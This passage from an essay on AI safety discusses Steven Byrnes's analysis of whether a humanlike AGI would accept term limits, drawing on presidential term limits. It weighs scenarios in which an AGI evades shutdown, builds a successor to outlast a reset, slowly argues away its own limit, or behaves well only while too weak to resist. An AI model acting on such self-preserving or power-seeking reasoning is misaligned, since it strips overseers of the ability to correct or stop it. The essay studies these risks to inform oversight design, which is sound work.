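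If the training worked on an AGI, this would be the only one of these proposals that didn't depend on the AGI's chance of success. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of evading shutdown would have no reason to try if all it could gain was more time. But the proposal might not make it accept a term limit, because an AGI that lost its authority could go on running, just as a president goes on living after leaving office. It would then be comparing two futures of the same length, one with power and one without, and could still prefer the one with power.

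It is also unclear how the agent would regard a reset. If it counted the restored copy as itself, the reset would not end its run, so it could still object to losing what it had learned. Training of this kind removes only the wish for more time and leaves the dominance drive intact, so an agent that was content to stop on Friday might spend Thursday building a successor to continue its work. Designers would need to rule that out separately.

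### Whether virtue survives without equals

A humanlike AGI might also step down on time because it thought it should, just as many people keep promises they could safely break. But Byrnes worries that such virtue works only between people of comparable power, and he tests this worry against his own honesty.

A person tempted to say something dishonest may picture getting caught and feeling ashamed, because that could happen. An AGI might never picture this if nobody could expose its lies.

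Byrnes doubts that fear of exposure fully explains his behaviour. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he will openly disagree with people he knows will think less of him for it. He concludes that he mostly cares about living up to his self-image as honest and correct. People can even want to look good to a cartoon character, who can't catch or punish them.

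In Byrnes's dialogue, the pessimist replies that such pride may last only if contact with real people sometimes checks it, since people tend to start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist hopes designers could find what makes this contact necessary and adjust it in an AGI. Byrnes partly agrees with the optimist.

Pride that lasted without such checks would change the result of the illustration more than a better exit would. Suppose an AGI would be so ashamed of clinging to power that successful evasion was worth only 40 to it instead of 100. It would then accept an exit worth 50, however likely evasion was to succeed. It would still refuse a permanent exit worth 20 if evasion had more than a 50 per cent chance of success, so even a proud agent might need some prospect of return.

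An AGI that was proud of obeying the rules could also get rid of its term limit by changing the rules. Byrnes suggests that an AGI with both a long-term goal and a desire to follow society's norms might slowly change the norms until they permitted what it wanted, perhaps without intending to. Presidents deliberately did something similar when they amended their constitutions instead of defying them. An AGI might sincerely argue for abolishing its own term limit, and it would probably argue very well.

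The optimist answers that an AGI with enough foresight would notice what it was doing and disapprove. Byrnes ends up treating the problem as something that could go wrong in practice, not as proof that the approach must fail. The optimist's answer relies on the AGI judging its own conduct fairly, which is hard for anyone who stands to gain from that conduct.

### Who would make it leave

Presidential term limits have held mostly where outsiders were strong enough to resist the president, and seldom depended on his virtue alone. In the illustration, such outsiders lower the agent's chance of evading its limit successfully. If they cut that chance from 95 per cent to below 50, a risk-neutral agent will accept an exit with a prospect of return. Punishment is a poor substitute because, with the chance still at 95 per cent, the agent would try to evade the limit unless the penalty for failure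 exceeded 900, nine times the value of success.

The comparison with presidents doesn't hold if the AGI doesn't need people, for example because it can use copies of itself as soldiers and officials. It could also choose a copy as its successor, and that copy would share its aims, at least at first.

An AGI might judge its chances of breaking a limit more accurately than presidents who overestimate their support, and so make fewer premature attempts. Its designers might then see years of good behaviour and be unable to tell whether it accepted the limit or was still too weak to break it.

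Other AGIs might be strong enough to enforce the limit on an AGI, as ambitious colleagues did with leaders in some ruling parties. They would have to be independent of it, since copies with the same goals would have little reason to oppose it. Even independent AGIs might prefer to share power with it. Presidents' rivals could make such bargains too, but citizens could still strike or protest. Strikes and protests would matter much less to a group of AGIs that no longer needed human workers.

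Outsiders would have the most influence while the AGI still relied on people for electricity, computer chips and money. During that time they could test whether it gave up authority when asked, and refuse to let it control its own electricity supply or choose its own overseers. If they waited until it could do both, it could refuse to step down.
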